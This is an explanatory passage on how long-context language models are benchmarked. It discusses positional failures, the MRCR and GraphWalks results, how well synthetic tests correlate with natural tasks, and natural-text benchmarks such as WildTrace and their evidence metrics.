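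For example, a test could use a long list of roads between towns. A retrieval question could ask which towns have a direct road to Arden, a linking question where a traveller ends up after a series of turns, and a global question which town has the most roads. All three types of question use the same text, so its length, vocabulary and filler can't explain a difference in score.

Cao and colleagues tested 14 models and found that performance dropped substantially on the harder tasks, which also required the models to reason in writing. Although the questions share the same text, they can still differ in the number of relevant tokens, the number of steps and the answer prior.

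### Failures that depend on position

Needle tests usually vary where the fact appears, but tests of reasoning over long documents rarely do, because the evidence in a real document is wherever its author put it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, reviewed 11 long-context benchmarks in May 2026 and found that none controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks.

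They tested the effect of position with school maths problems, which the models could easily solve when given each problem alone. They put each problem either in the middle of the input or at the end, and filled the rest with other maths problems or ordinary prose. Each score below comes from 50 problems. For these scores, the filler is other maths problems, with solutions in the 64,000-token inputs and without them in the 8,000-token inputs.

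| Model | 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | 8,000 tokens: end | Middle | Middle, with a copy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% | 96% |

These five models would score nearly the same on a benchmark that puts every question at the end of the input. When the question is in the middle of a long input, MiMo-v2-Flash almost always fails, while GLM-5.1 loses no accuracy. Newer models generally do better when the question is placed among solved problems, but all of them still lose accuracy when it is placed among unsolved ones.

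Distance can't be the main cause, because the middle of an 8,000-token input is only about 4,000 tokens from the end. The models often answered the wrong problem. In the first five models tested, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end.

The recovery in the last column is consistent with a positional effect, as Zhang and colleagues say, but it would also occur if the models simply tended to answer the last problem they read. A designer could separate the two explanations by giving the target problem a unique label and repeating that label in the final instruction. If accuracy stayed low for targets in the middle, the models would be failing to use a problem they had clearly been told to solve.

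The beginning of the input is further from the answer than the middle is, yet earlier work had found retrieval easiest there. Du and colleagues put the evidence at the very beginning for that reason when they tested whether length alone hurts performance. A report of dependency distance should therefore say where in the input the evidence lies, as well as how far it is from the question.

### Multi-round recall and GraphWalks

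AI companies have tested their own models with multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) and GraphWalks. In MRCR, the model is given a long conversation in which a user asks for many pieces of writing, such as poems and essays on various topics, and must reproduce one of them. In some versions, several of the requests are alike, and the model has to identify the right piece by its order among the pieces written for those requests, which are called needles. With eight needles, a model that found all eight but chose among them at random would pick the right one 12.5% of the time.

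GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between nodes. In one task, the model must find a node's parents, meaning every node with a link to it, which it can do by checking each link once. In the other, it must do a breadth-first search, finding the nodes one link away from a starting node, then using these to find the nodes two links away, and so on. Each round depends on the one before, so a missed link early on can cause further errors.

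OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives recent MRCR scores. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, reports GraphWalks figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Anthropic released in June.

| Test | Input length | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles | 256,000–512,000 tokens | GPT-6 Astra: 100.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5% |
| MRCR, eight needles | 512,000–1 million | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8% |
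| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 256,000 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, parents | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5: 97.5 | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.3 |

The GraphWalks figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and extra nodes. MRCR is almost solved even at a million tokens, so it can no longer separate the best models. Scores on breadth-first search still had some room to improve in June. Readers can't tell from the table whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are better with long inputs, because each company reported a different test.

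Such comparisons are also becoming harder to make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has only one benchmark in its long-context section, ProgramBench. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for four recent Chinese models and found no scores from the seven families of long-context benchmarks they were tracking. The tables instead had coding and agent tasks, which may need long inputs but don't show where in the input a model fails.

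Scores on the same test can depend on how the tester runs it. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, tested several models on both benchmarks with default settings, without adjusting how long the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 scored 81.4% on finding parents but only 29.4% on breadth-first search, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.9% and 80.3%. The default settings may have hurt GPT-5.1 on breadth-first search, which takes more steps. Su and colleagues attribute most of another model's low MRCR score to answers in a format that their software couldn't read.

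### Correlation with natural tasks

A company choosing a model to read contracts wants to know whether a model that scores well at finding planted facts will also do well on contracts. Researchers usually test a group of models on both kinds of task and correlate the scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that one score does not help predict the other.

HELMET, a suite that includes many realistic tasks, is the usual source for a sceptical answer. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) cites it as evidence that synthetic tests such as RULER and MRCR don't predict performance on downstream tasks. Later studies suggest that the answer depends on which synthetic test one uses:

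| Synthetic test | Compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBioBench | HELMET | 12 | 0.85 |
| Xiao and colleagues' needle test | average of three natural-text benchmarks | 11 | 0.95 |
| Xiao and colleagues' test with misleading distractors | same | 11 | 0.94 |
| Xiao and colleagues' test of logical relations | same | 11 | 0.77 |
| GSM-Infinite | same | 11 | 0.70 |
| Oolong-synth | same | 11 | 0.17 |

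Yang and colleagues also found that LongBioBench correlated less well with RULER (0.56) than with HELMET. The 0.56 can be misread as RULER's correlation with HELMET, which the two published coefficients don't determine. If all the comparisons used the same models, that correlation could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.91. The coefficients do show that a synthetic test can correlate less with another synthetic test than with a realistic suite.

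The other five rows come from *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Its needle test has the highest correlation of all, which seems surprising given how much needle tests have been criticized. But this one requires more than retrieval, because the model has to find the right questions among small ones planted in the text and then answer them. Scores ranged from about 5% to 74%, wide enough to separate the models well.

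If every model gets the same score on a synthetic test, the test can't predict which one will do better on other tasks, whatever skill it requires. *CoPE* (2026), which compares ways of encoding token positions, found that every method was nearly perfect on RULER's needle tasks between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, despite significant gaps between the methods on real-world tasks. On another synthetic test, all the methods stayed at about 35% from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

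Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.96. The models that Xiao and colleagues compared range from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so an ordinary test with short questions might have predicted the natural-text scores nearly as well. A better study would include such a test and check whether adding the long-context test improves the prediction.

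Training experiments provide more direct causal evidence. Xiao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 of their synthetic examples, and its average over six long-context benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. Su and colleagues found gains in the opposite direction after training a model on questions about web pages, program files and database tables that AI agents had consulted during real tasks. Its score rose from 50.2% to 68.3% on MRCR and from 69.9% to 77.5% on GraphWalks, both synthetic tests. These gains suggest that natural and synthetic tasks require some of the same skills, although part of each gain may come from better general reasoning.

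### Tests on natural texts

The alternative is to test models on documents people wrote for other purposes. In *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a planted fact may differ from the surrounding text in style or position, and that a model can use those differences to find it. They therefore looked for evidence already in the documents, and wrote a question only after finding several passages, far apart, that together supported an answer.

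One of their questions, on a literary work of about 950,000 tokens, asks the model to compare two episodes in which missing letters or messages make an innocent character look guilty. The evidence for one is about 9% of the way through the work and for the other at 80–82%, so about 690,000 tokens separate the first relevant passage from the last. In the first episode, an aunt secretly burns the letters. In the second, a marriage certificate turns up, and a soldier's injury and letters that went astray explain the silence.

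The question is unlike any in the needle tests because no single sentence in the book says how the two episodes differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained the difference and scored 96.7%. GPT-5.1 left out most of the second episode and scored 45.7%. Qwen3.7-Plus merged the two episodes into one general misunderstanding and scored 36.7%.

WildTrace has 481 questions on 214 documents, including incident reports and lesser-known fiction in English and Chinese. The best of 18 systems scored 75.3%. To guard against shortcuts, Chen and colleagues removed each passage in turn and rejected a question if the rest was enough to answer it. They also asked the questions without the document, to catch answers the models had already learned, and this check rejected 38% of the candidates in validation. Of the 3,506 candidate questions, 13.7% passed all the checks.

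The high rejection rate supports both sides of the argument. Natural texts do contain scattered, implicit evidence that generators rarely produce. But most questions that seem to need such evidence turn out to be flawed, and a benchmark with fewer checks would have kept them. A published novel may also be in every tested model's training data, a risk that using freshly generated facts avoids.

Scoring is also less exact, because three AI judges grade each WildTrace answer against a list of criteria, whereas a program can mark an alphabetical run as right or wrong. One model scored 0 on the question about the letters because the text exceeded its maximum input length. That limit matters to users, but exceeding it, like running out of memory on Path-X, is not evidence of poor reasoning.

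*PRELUDE* (2025), another natural-text test, tries to get around memorisation by giving the model an invented backstory for a character and asking whether it is consistent with the book. The answer can't have been in the training data, even if the book was. *LooGLE v2* (2025) asks questions about material other than fiction, such as legal cases, financial reports and program code. *LongBench Pro* (2026) uses natural documents in English and Chinese and labels each question by how much of the context it requires.

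Designers can also measure the properties of natural questions that they can't control. Qin and colleagues collected 6,550 questions on documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, located the supporting evidence, and calculated

scope = evidence tokens / all tokens

dispersion = irrelevant tokens between the first and last piece of evidence / all irrelevant tokens

For example, suppose a 100,000-token report has three relevant passages of 200 tokens, which begin at tokens 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000. The scope is 0.6% and the dispersion is about 50%. Qin and colleagues also had a language model estimate the reasoning depth, the number of steps that must follow one another. They then compared questions from the same source, holding the other properties constant:

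| Property raised from the 25th to the 75th percentile | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Context length | −1.7 points |
| Evidence scope | −2.1 points |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 points |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 points |

The amount of evidence and the depth of reasoning each affect performance about as much as length does, which is a good reason to report them, but all the effects are small. The predicted loss with length is 2.0 points when the evidence is widely dispersed and 1.1 points when it is concentrated, although Qin and colleagues say that performance "degrades sharply" with length when the evidence is dispersed. The estimates of depth are rough, since a second model assigned the same depth to only 66% of the questions.

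These are associations, and questions with scattered evidence may be harder for other reasons. Qin and colleagues propose changing the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and the reasoning the same. WildTrace could support this experiment because its designers checked that strong readers could answer each question from the relevant passages alone. Testing a model on those passages alone, then with more and more of the original document around them, would show how much of its error comes from finding the evidence and how much from reasoning about it.
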